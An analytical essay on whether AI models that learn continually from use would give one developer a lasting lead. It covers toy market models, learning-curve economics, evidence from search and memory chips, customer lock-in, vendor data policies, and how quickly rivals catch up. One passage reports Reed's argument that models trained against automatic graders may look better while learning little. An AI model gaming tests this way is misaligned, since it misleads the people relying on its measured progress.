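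In August 2026 Patel predicted that the benefits of being ahead would grow faster once models trained on their use. The best model would get the most complicated and valuable work, which would give it the most useful feedback. He expects developers to subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, much as Google gives away search. Developers might also withhold their best models from companies that don't agree to this. A developer with close rivals would find that hard to enforce, because those companies could use a rival's model instead.

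*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a different loop. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In January 2027 it is training Agent-2, a model designed never to finish learning. Every day the company updates the weights using data that the previous day's version generated. It also spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks. OpenBrain doesn't learn from customers, because it keeps Agent-2 for its own AI research, where the model triples the pace of progress in algorithms. The company's lead grows through computing power and research, so it doesn't need the largest market share. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo says he still expects something like this, but thinks it will take longer.

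### When a small lead grows

A simple model shows what the customer loop needs in order to work. It is an invented illustration and does not come from data on any real market. Two developers compete, and the leader's product is better by d points on some scale of quality. The leader's share of the market is

1 / (1 + e^(−b·d))

where b measures how sensitive users are to quality. With b = 0.2, a lead of one point wins 55 per cent of the market and a lead of ten points wins 88 per cent. The leader's share minus the follower's works out as tanh(b·d/2), a function that rises from 0 when the products are equal towards 1 when the leader has everything.

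Suppose each developer learns in proportion to its share, and k is the number of points a year that a developer would learn from the whole market. The leader then gains k·tanh(b·d/2) points a year on the follower. Spillovers, meaning whatever part of the leader's progress reaches its rival, close the gap at a rate m. Together these give

yearly change in d = k·tanh(b·d/2) − m·d

When x is small, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small lead changes by about (k·b/2 − m)·d a year. It grows only if k·b/2 is greater than m.

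With k = 10 and b = 0.2, k·b/2 is 1. If m is 3, spillovers outweigh the leader's gain from having more users, and a small lead halves about every four months. If m is 0.5, the lead grows. A lead of one point at first gains about half a point a year, takes a little over five years to reach ten points, and settles near 19. It stops there because the leader can't learn from more than the whole market, while the amount that spills over keeps rising with the gap. By then the leader has 98 per cent of the market, so a limited lead in quality can still mean near-total dominance.

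In December 2025, Patel did not expect runaway gains for the first developer to make continual learning work, because rivals would soon reproduce it. He made an exception for a complete solution that arrived suddenly, with no earlier version for rivals to learn from. In August 2026, he expected the returns to being ahead to accelerate. These predictions seem to conflict, but in the model they can both be true. Continual learning raises k, which makes each extra point of market share more valuable, but the lead still shrinks if m is high enough.

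How readily users switch to a better product affects the outcome as much as the speed of learning does. If they switch readily, a small lead in quality quickly brings in more sessions to learn from. Customers who stay because switching is difficult or expensive weaken this feedback loop, though they also protect their current supplier. Easy switching also helps a rival that overtakes the leader by other means, such as better research, because the rival then gains the extra users and sessions.

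Nadella's point about fields and countries would change what the equation describes. If lessons from legal work help little with chip design, each field has its own gap and its own leader. One developer could dominate accounting while another dominated medicine, and a developer with a large overall share might lead in neither.

### What the millionth session adds

Learning would probably grow more slowly than market share. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives the example of AI consultants, where the first thousand would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would each learn less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he suspects that learning will follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

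He doesn't give an exponent, but if learning rose with the number of copies to the power 0.3, for example, a million copies would learn about eight times as much as a thousand, and the millionth would add less than 1 per cent of what the thousandth did. If learning rises with market share in the same way, a developer with half the market learns 81 per cent as much as it would with all of it, so being second in the market is only a small handicap.

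With the same values of k and b, a small lead would now grow only if m were below about 0.49. At m = 0.5, where the lead previously settled near 19 points, it therefore shrinks to zero. This may take a very long time because the two forces almost balance. A ten-point lead shrinks at first by about 0.7 points a year, but a two-point lead shrinks by only 0.03 points a year, so a developer could stay slightly ahead for decades.

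*AI 2027* also assumes diminishing returns, although its feedback loop runs inside one company. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

Experience may keep adding value for much longer in some jobs than in consulting, because rare cases determine whether a worker can be trusted to act alone. Suppose a dangerous fault in a power station appears once in every ten million sessions. A model that has learned from one million sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of having met the fault, while one that has learned from 30 million has a 95 per cent chance. A customer who must not miss the fault has good reason to prefer the second model's developer, even if both models handle ordinary days equally well. Handling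 the last few per cent of cases can also be worth more than all the earlier improvement, because only a model that handles them can work without supervision.

But the model may not learn from a case it meets only once, because a single update changes so little. The developer might do better to store the rare case as a note. A model that generalises well might even handle the fault without having seen it, by reasoning from how the equipment works. The long tail therefore gives an advantage to a developer that can collect many cases and learn from very few examples of each.

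The growth of a lead also depends on how much remains to be learned. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI companies have almost no useful data for most kinds of work. Programmers put their work itself on public sites such as GitHub, but people who negotiate with investors mostly publish descriptions and advice. Training on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. If he is right, a model would learn a great deal from its first months of real use in such fields, and a developer with no access to them would fall behind. This argument concerns early use, so it doesn't contradict Patel's guess that a model learns little from the millionth session.

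### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied similar loops for decades, mostly in factories, where the cost of making each unit falls as a firm gains experience. They call this the learning curve. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modelled two firms competing for a series of buyers. In their model, each sale lets the firm that wins it make the next unit more cheaply.

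They asked whether the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and whether that probability rises as its lead gets longer. Both hold if the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits. In between, neither is guaranteed, because the follower can also cut its prices to gain experience. In this model, costs stop falling after a certain number of sales. A follower that keeps selling eventually reaches that number too, and the leader's cost advantage disappears, so a lead can reinforce itself for a time and still be temporary.

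In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues added the possibility that firms forget, as a factory does when experienced workers leave. They found that forgetting can make dominance last rather than reduce the leader's advantage, because a follower with few sales may lose experience as fast as it gains it and never reach the bottom of the learning curve. Depending on the rates of learning and forgetting, the market can end with one firm modestly ahead or with an almost complete monopoly, and sometimes the same rates allow more than one outcome.

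This result matters for continual learning because AI models forget too, and their lessons go out of date when a law changes or a company replaces its software. If most lessons lasted only a year, a developer with few users might never build up enough of them. But the leader's old records would also lose their value, so a newcomer would only have to match the leader's recent experience. Which effect is stronger depends on how many sessions a developer needs each year to stay current.

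Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model a case closer to AI, in which firms improve their products with customers' data. They separate learning across users from learning within one user's history, which correspond to pooled and customer-specific learning. The leader's advantage depends on the shape of each firm's learning curve, how much data each has gathered, and what customers believe. Beliefs matter because a company choosing an AI supplier for several years cares about how good the model will become. If most companies expect one developer to stay ahead, they have a reason to choose it today, and the data from their sessions then helps it stay ahead.

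An earlier version, *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020), gives three ways learning from customer data differs from learning in a factory. It makes the product more valuable to customers, whereas factory learning makes it cheaper to produce. The product can improve separately for each customer. It can also improve while the customer is still using it, as a model that updates every day would. The last two differences give customers more reason to stay with a supplier than they would have with a factory product.

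Even so, Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning* that when data does produce network effects, they are usually weaker than ordinary ones. A messaging service becomes more useful to someone as soon as a friend joins. Another customer's data helps that person only if the product learns something new from it that they need, and it may learn very little from the millionth customer. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu says of the belief that a data loop will eventually push competitors aside, "this thinking is usually wrong". He was generalising from products with a much narrower range of things to learn than a general-purpose assistant has.

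Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, summarise a more pessimistic model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, in which a firm with more information about its users can innovate more cheaply. If a smaller firm produced something better, the leader could imitate it at lower cost and regain its position. Investors foresee this and don't fund the smaller firm, so the leader keeps its lead unchallenged and has little reason to innovate either. Unlike the investors in this model, AI investors have so far put billions into new laboratories, but they might become more cautious if a leader's model were visibly learning from most of the world's office work.

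### Evidence from search engines

Web search is probably the best existing test of the loop. Users' clicks show which results were useful, and the search engine can use this information to improve later results. Google has about 90 per cent of the world market, which might suggest that the loop made it dominant.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured both halves of the loop in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). To see how data affects quality, they used records from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the previous year and followed each for a year. Bing changed the top result for a term as people searched for it, and the researchers estimated how much these changes raised the share of users who clicked on the top result.

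More data helped, but with diminishing returns. The relationship was close to logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of searches gave roughly the same improvement. Going from 5,000 searches to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 50 to 100. The researchers calculated that if Bing had all of Google's data, the share of users clicking on its top result would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

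An experiment with 2,354 desktop users, 96 per cent of whom searched mostly with Google, tested how quality affects use. The researchers paid some of the Google users to try Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of its results. These people rated the results as less relevant, yet the reversal lowered Bing's share of users by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the true effect could have been as large as 9 points.

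In the simple model's terms, both k and b looked small. When Allcott and colleagues combined their estimates in a simulation, giving Google's data to Bing left Google's share of the American desktop market unchanged at 88.9 per cent. Users' unfamiliarity with Bing seemed to explain more of Google's position. When offered $10, 58 per cent of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks, and a third of those kept it when they could choose freely again. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

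If returns to data are logarithmic, a developer that always has eight times as much data as another stays three doublings ahead, so its lead neither grows nor shrinks, however much data both collect. A lead that comes only from starting earlier shrinks over time. Suppose one developer begins learning from use a year before its rival, and both get the same amount of use every year. After the rival's first year, the leader has twice as much data, but after the rival's tenth year it has only 10 per cent more. Starting first would matter in the long run only if it also brought the developer a larger share of use.

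The estimates of the value of data are less certain than the experiment's results, and Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative. The estimates come from new search terms and might not apply to common ones. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five economists had worked for its research arm, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

Klein and colleagues found larger effects at a much smaller company. Cliqz, a Munich search engine, agreed in April 2020 to keep its algorithm fixed while varying how much data on past searches it could use, from all of it down to 0.1 per cent. The researchers sorted 5,000 German users' search terms into five groups by popularity. More than 560 people then rated results for about 500 of the terms without knowing which search engine had produced them.

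In an experiment shortly before the search engine Cliqz announced its closure, its results for popular searches stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare searches were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for popular ones. Rare searches made up 74 per cent of the traffic, so the gap affected most searches.

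The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they examined search engines of different sizes. Bing already had a great deal of data, while Cliqz was small enough that more data still improved its results a lot. Klein and colleagues also asked people to judge quality, whereas the Bing study inferred it from clicks. Together, the studies suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leader's usage may be able to compete, but one with a thousandth will struggle. If AI models learn in a similar way, pooled learning is more likely to leave the market with a few strong developers than with one.

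Counting searches alone may understate the leader's advantage. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found, using data from Yahoo, that the search engine learned faster from users in general when it had more information about each one. An AI model might also learn more efficiently from all its users if it has more information about each of them. After working with an accountant for months, for example, it can better judge whether her complaint reveals a general mistake or only her preference for short reports.

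The comparison with search could overstate or understate how much a lead would grow. A click teaches a search engine which link to show, whereas a correction at work might teach an AI model a method that it can use on many other tasks. This could make each session more valuable, but it could also help a smaller developer learn enough from fewer sessions. Companies that pay for AI models probably compare them more carefully than people compare free search engines, so quality may have more effect on market share. Even in search, a lead in usage isn't always permanent, since Google overtook Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s.

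### Evidence from memory chips

The search studies measure how much a company learns from its own users, but not how much of that learning reaches its rivals. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured both in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They used quarterly figures for individual makers of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. On average, doubling a firm's experience cut its costs by about 20 per cent.

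Firms also learned from one another. A chip that a firm made itself taught it about three times as much as a chip that another firm made. Rivals were therefore a weaker source of learning per chip, but there were many more of their chips to learn from. If one firm has made 40 per cent of all chips so far and another has made 20 per cent, the first has twice as much experience of its own. Counting each rival's chip as a third of a chip changes the totals:

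leader: 40 + 60/3 = 60

follower: 20 + 80/3 ≈ 47

With spillovers, the leader has only about 29 per cent more experience than the follower, so its costs are about 8 per cent lower instead of 20 per cent lower. Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned as much from rivals in other countries as from those in their own.

They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of the seven generations, so a leader often had to rebuild its advantage. AI developers may keep more of what they learn. A new model doesn't automatically contain what its predecessor learned from use, but the developer can train it on the stored sessions or distil the old model into it. The developer would lose the sessions customers have asked it to delete, and some of the old lessons would be about mistakes the new model no longer makes.

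Chip makers mainly learned how to get more working chips from each silicon wafer, and they learned this inside factories that rivals couldn't enter. AI developers sell access to the model that has done the learning, so rivals can study its answers. Spillovers between AI developers could therefore be stronger than a ratio of one to three suggests. But they could be weaker for lessons that depend on customers' confidential work, because a rival might not know to ask about those lessons.

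### Whether to release early or hold back

A developer's best time to release a model depends on where it expects to learn most. If it expects to learn mostly from customers, it loses learning with every month it delays. Patel points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned continually, a rival could release a slightly worse model in February and have four months of experience with customers by the time Mythos came out. In the simple model with k = 10, a developer that would have had half the market gives up about 1.7 points of quality (10 × ½ × ⅓) by waiting four months.

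A developer that held back its new model would still collect feedback from its older one, which would remain in use. This feedback would be less useful to the new model than responses to its own work, but the model could still learn a little from complaints about another model's answers through self-distillation. The developer could also give the new model to a few trusted customers first, which would bring in some of the most valuable sessions without a public release. If returns diminish as quickly as Patel suspects, the model might learn from those few customers a large part of what it would learn from the whole market.

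Continual learning would also make developers lose more by delaying a release for safety testing. A developer that spends six weeks on expert safety tests now mainly gives up six weeks of sales. With continual learning, it would also miss six weeks of learning from users while a less careful rival gained that experience. The pressure to release early would be greatest when competing models were similar in quality, because a small difference would then determine which developer received the next round of user sessions.

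Learning from internal use creates the opposite incentive, to withhold the model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public partly because the model could be dangerous, but also because the company wants to concentrate on research. Further training is still bringing large gains, so Kokotajlo and colleagues see no particular reason for OpenBrain to sell a product at that point. Withholding the model also prevents rivals from studying its answers. In the simple model, this secrecy lowers m, but not to zero. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights a month later.

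Reed thinks a company that learned only from itself would eventually mistake better test scores for real progress. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Models trained to score well on such tests for a year could appear to improve quickly while learning little that was useful outside the laboratory. He applies the same argument to continual learning itself, because researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing it on varied real problems, and customers have most of those problems.

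Programming and AI research are partial exceptions. A developer's own engineers do this work every day and notice when a change to the model makes it harder. Reed also treats programming as a special case, because written code is the work itself and not just a description of it. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about improving a model at AI research from internal use alone. To train a model to handle insurance claims or run a warehouse, it needs people who do those jobs, whether it finds them by selling the model, paying for recordings of their work, or going into the business itself.

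A developer could sell one version of its model and keep a stronger one for its own research. Customers would then be training the weaker model, and the developer would have to transfer what it learned to the stronger one. The longer the developer kept the two versions separate, the less the customers' feedback would match the mistakes the stronger model made.

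## How learning about one customer could lock that customer in

A developer can also keep customers because its model has learned their work, even if what it learns is useless to anyone else. Patel thinks this would protect AI companies in a way that nothing does now, since he can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. When he asked Dario Amodei how AI developers would make money, Amodei pointed to cloud providers, which earn high margins on similar services. Patel objects that cloud providers can charge so much because switching between them is slow and expensive. He expects the same to become true of models once they improve from session to session. Switching models would then be like replacing an employee who has months of experience in the organisation with a new one who has to be trained from scratch.

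### What it costs to replace an experienced model

According to Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. With a model that learns, most of that investment is the time the customer's staff spent correcting the model.

The size of the cost depends on how much better the experienced model is and how long a replacement takes to catch up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's model is worth $20,000 a month more than a newly installed one, because it knows which clients have special terms and which reports the directors actually read. If a replacement closes this gap at an even pace over six months, the company loses

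½ × $20,000 × 6 = $60,000

If the replacement needs only one month, the loss is $10,000. Better learning methods could therefore weaken the lock-in that continual learning creates. A new employee can learn only as fast as the work arrives, but a new model could train on the records of all the old model's sessions within days, if the company had kept them. Patel's comparison fits best if models still need months of fresh experience to learn a job.

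### Cheap at first, then expensive

In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two equally good suppliers compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s. In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than c₂, and the customer would lose s by switching, so the current supplier can charge almost c₂ + s. Both suppliers foresee this, so they bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s to win the customer.

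If serving the company costs $100,000 a year and switching would cost it $60,000, the company pays $40,000 in the first year and $160,000 in the second. The total is $200,000, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. Banks do something similar when they offer gifts to people who open an account. Farrell and Klemperer warn that the early discount seldom matches the later gain so exactly in real markets. Suppliers often give back less in discounts than they later gain, and Farrell and Klemperer think that, on balance, switching costs probably raise prices.

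A supplier can keep the customer even after falling behind. Suppose that in the second year a rival offers a better model, worth an extra $40,000 a year to the company, for $100,000. Because switching would cost the company $60,000, the current supplier can still charge up to $120,000 (100,000 + 60,000 − 40,000), which leaves it a profit of $20,000. But the company would pay the switching cost only once, while the better model would benefit it every year. If the current supplier cut its price to $100,000, switching would be worthwhile only if the company expected the rival to stay ahead for more than 18 months. Lock-in of this size therefore protects a supplier mainly against rivals whose lead is brief.

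Some evidence from computing suggests that experience with a supplier can lock a customer in. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Shane Greenstein of mainframe purchases by American federal agencies in the 1970s. The agencies tended to buy from the vendor they already used, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons they might have preferred it.

### Why only the early customers help the first mover

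Unlike pooled learning, customer-specific learning helps a developer keep its existing customers whether it is ahead or behind. Once several developers offered it, the leader would find it as hard to win a laggard's customers as the laggard would to win the leader's. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs discourage sellers from trying to take one another's customers. They also find that small newcomers can do quite well in such markets by serving new buyers, who don't yet face switching costs.

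The first mover gains its advantage while nobody else offers a model that learns. In the example above, two suppliers competed to sign the company and gave back the $60,000 in advance. A supplier with the only model that learns doesn't have to do this. It can charge $100,000 in the first year, the same as rivals whose models don't learn, and $160,000 in the second, so it keeps the extra $60,000 from each customer. Once rivals also offer models that learn, competition for new customers eliminates this gain.

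The value of this lock-in depends on how many customers sign up during the head start. If 1,000 similar companies adopted such models at a steady rate over five years, a supplier with a six-month head start would sign 100 of them and gain $6 million. With a two-year head start, it would sign 400. Big organisations tend to be slow to change suppliers, so fewer would sign early. They are also the customers that can afford to run a private copy of a model, and they have the most power to negotiate better terms.

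### What a departing customer can take with it

What a model has learned about a customer is easiest to move to another company's model when it is stored as plain-text notes. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* already covers chats that people import from other companies' assistants. The new model might use the notes less well than the old one did, but the customer would not lose the information in them.

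An adapter is harder to move because it works only with its base model. In the two-weight model, task A is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and task B is to output 3 for (1, 0). A base model with weights (1, 1) already gets task A right, and an adapter that adds (2, −2) changes the weights to (3, −1), which solves both tasks. Another base model, with weights (2, 0), also gets task A right, but attaching the same adapter changes its weights to (4, −2), so it outputs 4 on task B instead of 3. In a real network, the adapter's matrices may also be the wrong size for another model's layers.

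The same problem arises when a supplier replaces its own base model, because it then has to retrain every customer's adapter, probably from stored sessions. A customer that has kept those sessions could ask a rival to train an adapter from them too. A supplier that releases a new base model every few months will need a quick way to rebuild what its models have learned. If rivals also have one, the switching cost will be much lower than Patel suggests.

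When a customer leaves, it can't take the changes made to the developer's main weights. No developer would give a departing customer its most valuable model, and nobody could cleanly separate what the model learned from that customer from what it learned from everyone else.

European law does more to help customers recover their records than to help them recover the skills a model has learned from those records. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some conditions, to receive personal data they have provided in a machine-readable form. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers of cloud services to let customers switch and export their data, including inputs and outputs, and bans switching fees from January 2027. But the export requirement exempts material protected by the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. If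 a hosted AI service falls under the Act, a business could probably recover its session records, but it would have a weaker claim to an adapter trained on them. Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that make products compatible, because they think suppliers choose incompatibility too often.

### How customers could protect themselves

Patel expects large companies to see the danger of lock-in and try to avoid it. He thinks they will face a hard choice between accepting it and doing without a very useful feature, but they also have other options.

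A company could use two suppliers at once. Each model would learn from only half the work, and staff would have to correct both. But if learning grows with the logarithm of experience, as it roughly did for search engines, each model would lag a model that had learned from all the work by only the gain from one doubling of experience. Farrell and Klemperer point out that when a switching cost comes from learning, a buyer who has incurred it once can move freely between the two sellers.

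A customer could also agree on future prices with the supplier before signing. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, switching costs give suppliers no market power if they can commit to future prices and quality. A three-year cap on prices is easy to write into a contract. Quality is harder to guarantee, because the supplier could keep to the agreed price but give other customers its newer models first.

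A company that uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can keep both the base model and its own adapter and have any cloud provider run them. It would still have to train a new adapter for each new base model, and would give up any advantage the best closed models had.

Satya Nadella recommends going further and owning the whole system that does the learning. In a June 2026 essay reported by The Free Press Journal, he proposed judging a company's independence by whether it can replace a general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built into its own system. He explained how this might work in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. The company keeps private tests of what counts as good work, along with its own practice environment and records. It then runs competing models on the tests and chooses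 the best. The tests don't transfer any skill by themselves, but they show what a new model still has to learn, and the model can learn it from the records.

Microsoft would benefit if companies took this advice. Nadella agreed with his interviewer that companies could deeply customise a model's weights only with Microsoft's own MAI models, so a company that stopped depending on OpenAI or Anthropic might come to depend on Microsoft. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha points out that Microsoft already owns much of the software in which employees work and companies keep their data, but thinks Nadella is probably right. Lockwood agreed that companies should judge models by their own tests, but couldn't see how a learning loop would set an organisation apart.

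Two start-ups launched in late 2026 to sell something of this kind. Noeri, founded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, announced $110 million in funding on 16 November. Its system analyses a company's data and working methods, then improves the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step, and sometimes the weights. A person approves every change. Customers own the resulting workflows and models, subject to the licences of any models from other companies. A customer may therefore own its adapter but have no right to take the closed model that the adapter needs.

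Devotion AI Labs, which Tech.eu profiled in December, trains small models on how an organisation works and updates them continuously. These models rewrite each prompt before it goes to a leading model, which can come from any supplier. The client owns its data, and Devotion doesn't combine what its models learn from different clients. But Devotion keeps the techniques for retraining the small models, so a client could easily switch leading models but still find it hard to leave Devotion.

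Kevin Li, one of Devotion's founders, gives the example of a finance team with five conflicting sources of data, where a leading model can only guess which one the team trusts. That knowledge is useful, but staff could record it in one sentence in a file that any model could read. Devotion would have to show that its approach works for knowledge that staff can't state so easily. Neither company's launch announcement included measured results, and Devotion was still in commercial discussions with large European firms. Investors expect companies to pay for learning they control, but their investment is not evidence that the systems work.

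### Who may learn from whose data

A developer needs access to a customer's sessions to learn from them. The rules on access for consumers are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and the Gemini notice. The rules for businesses are in the same OpenAI page, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's privacy page for Workspace customers, updated in October 2026.

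| Developer | Consumer chats | Business data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | No training unless the organisation opts in or someone submits feedback |
| Google | May train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |

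Data policies affect how much a developer can learn. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. When an employee of a business customer clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and may train on it, unless the organisation has turned the buttons off. Google doesn't use such feedback to train the models behind its Workspace products. Its ban on training "outside your domain" seems to allow a model that learns for one organisation alone.

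OpenAI already offers some of the subsidies that Patel predicts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible customers who build software on its models can get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones if they share that traffic. Customers who share the data involved can also get seven free evaluation runs a week and lower prices for running certain fine-tuned models.

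These offers don't yet cover the most valuable work. The free tokens exclude tool use, which most agents depend on, and Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs. OpenAI also asks customers not to share anything confidential or proprietary, which would rule out most of what makes one company's work different from another's. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which organisations can share their Claude Code sessions. It mentions no discount, and Anthropic may keep the data for up to two years even if the organisation leaves.

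Patel thinks developers may eventually deny their best models to businesses that keep their sessions private, but none of these terms does so yet. Businesses may be more willing to permit learning that stays with them, because it doesn't help their competitors. If so, customer-specific learning will spread among them first, and developers may lock in many large customers before they can learn much from them that improves the model for everyone else.

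## How fast rivals could catch up

If a developer's model learns from its users, a rival might want to copy both the method and the experience. The method is how the developer trains on user sessions, merges the results and tests them. The experience is the sessions themselves and whatever the model has learned from them. A rival that copied the method perfectly would still start with a model that had no experience with users.

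### What each route carries

Rivals can learn methods from published research, and much of the work on continual learning is already public, including self-distillation and Google's designs with parts that change in use. Rivals can also build a similar system from an incomplete description. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months, although it scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

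Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of methods with them, including failed ones that papers rarely report. They may remember some general lessons about customers, but not the contents of millions of their sessions. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions and that the richest developers can pay the most, so these moves don't particularly favour developers that are behind.

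Rivals can also work out a method by using the product. For example, one could teach the leader's model an invented fact from one account and ask about it from another every hour. This would show whether the developer pools what its model learns across accounts and how often the model updates, though not how the developer filters out bad feedback. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons step by step before it answers, in September 2024 without showing users the full reasoning. Several rivals had similar models within months, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had built one in about two weeks.

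In distillation, a rival sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model picks up some of what the leader's model knows, including what it learned from customers, but the rival finds out little about the leader's training methods.

An open-weight release would give rivals more of what a model has learned than any other route, because the weights contain everything it has learned up to that date. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth* quotes Satya Nadella's warning that a model company can do all the hard work and still be "one copy away" from having it become a commodity, because someone with better data can take the copy and train it further. Cursor did something similar when it built Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi 2.5. But a developer whose lead came from its model's experience would have little reason to publish the weights.

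| Route | Method | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Often most of it | None |
| Staff who move | Most of it, including what failed | A few general lessons |
| The product's behaviour | Proof that it works, and some of how | Almost none |
| Distillation | Little | Whatever appears in the answers |
| Open-weight release | The design, but not the training process | Everything in the weights at that date |

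### Patel's two positions

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubted that the first developer would gain a runaway lead, partly because he expected a partial solution to come first. He thought rivals would try the new feature, work out how it was built, and soon release a slightly better version. His other reason was that people had expected earlier feedback loops, such as chat users' engagement and training text written by models, to put one company permanently ahead, but competition had only become fiercer. The three leading developers swapped places every month or so. He suspected that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering had cancelled out each advantage.

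Patel didn't withdraw this argument or offer evidence against it when he predicted accelerating returns in August 2026. In December he had mainly asked how long one developer could keep the method to itself. In August he assumed that continual learning worked and asked instead what a developer would gain from having the most experience. A rival that reproduces the method in four months would still have four months' less experience from sessions.

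Of the evidence in the December argument, the failed feedback loops bear most directly on experience, since a company with more chat users did have more conversations to learn from. But they were a weak test, because developers used those conversations only in occasional batches, if at all. Unless learning from use brings diminishing returns very early, the August prediction depends on whether rivals can get experience as easily as they get methods.

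### How long leads have lasted

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

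These figures count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. On the scores Epoch AI lists, OpenAI also seems to have held first place from December 2025 to June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's best model that June, well inside the margin of error. Companies have kept their leads longer than the seven-week figure suggests, but some of those leads were too small to matter much.

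The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long an ability takes to become available to everyone. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. An October 2025 estimate was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on newer tests of particular skills: about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October). These tests are much narrower than the index, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

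The spread of reasoning models is probably the closest precedent for a new way of learning. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls DeepSeek-R1, released four months after o1-preview, the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not fully catch up. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that a revised version of R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's release. DeepSeek took four months to publicly reproduce the method and about another four and a half to match the results.

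Cloutier and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, find that rivals have taken half as long to catch up in each era of language models as in the one before. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after only 4.8 months. But the trend is based on three eras whose boundaries the researchers chose, and developers can train models specifically for public benchmarks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, but the researchers still prefer Fable for their own work.

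The choice of test can change how far behind a rival appears to be. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's statement in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and reports that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. Axios presents this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, but those benchmarks mostly covered skills other than cyber. In October, Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber gap was still within Amodei's range.

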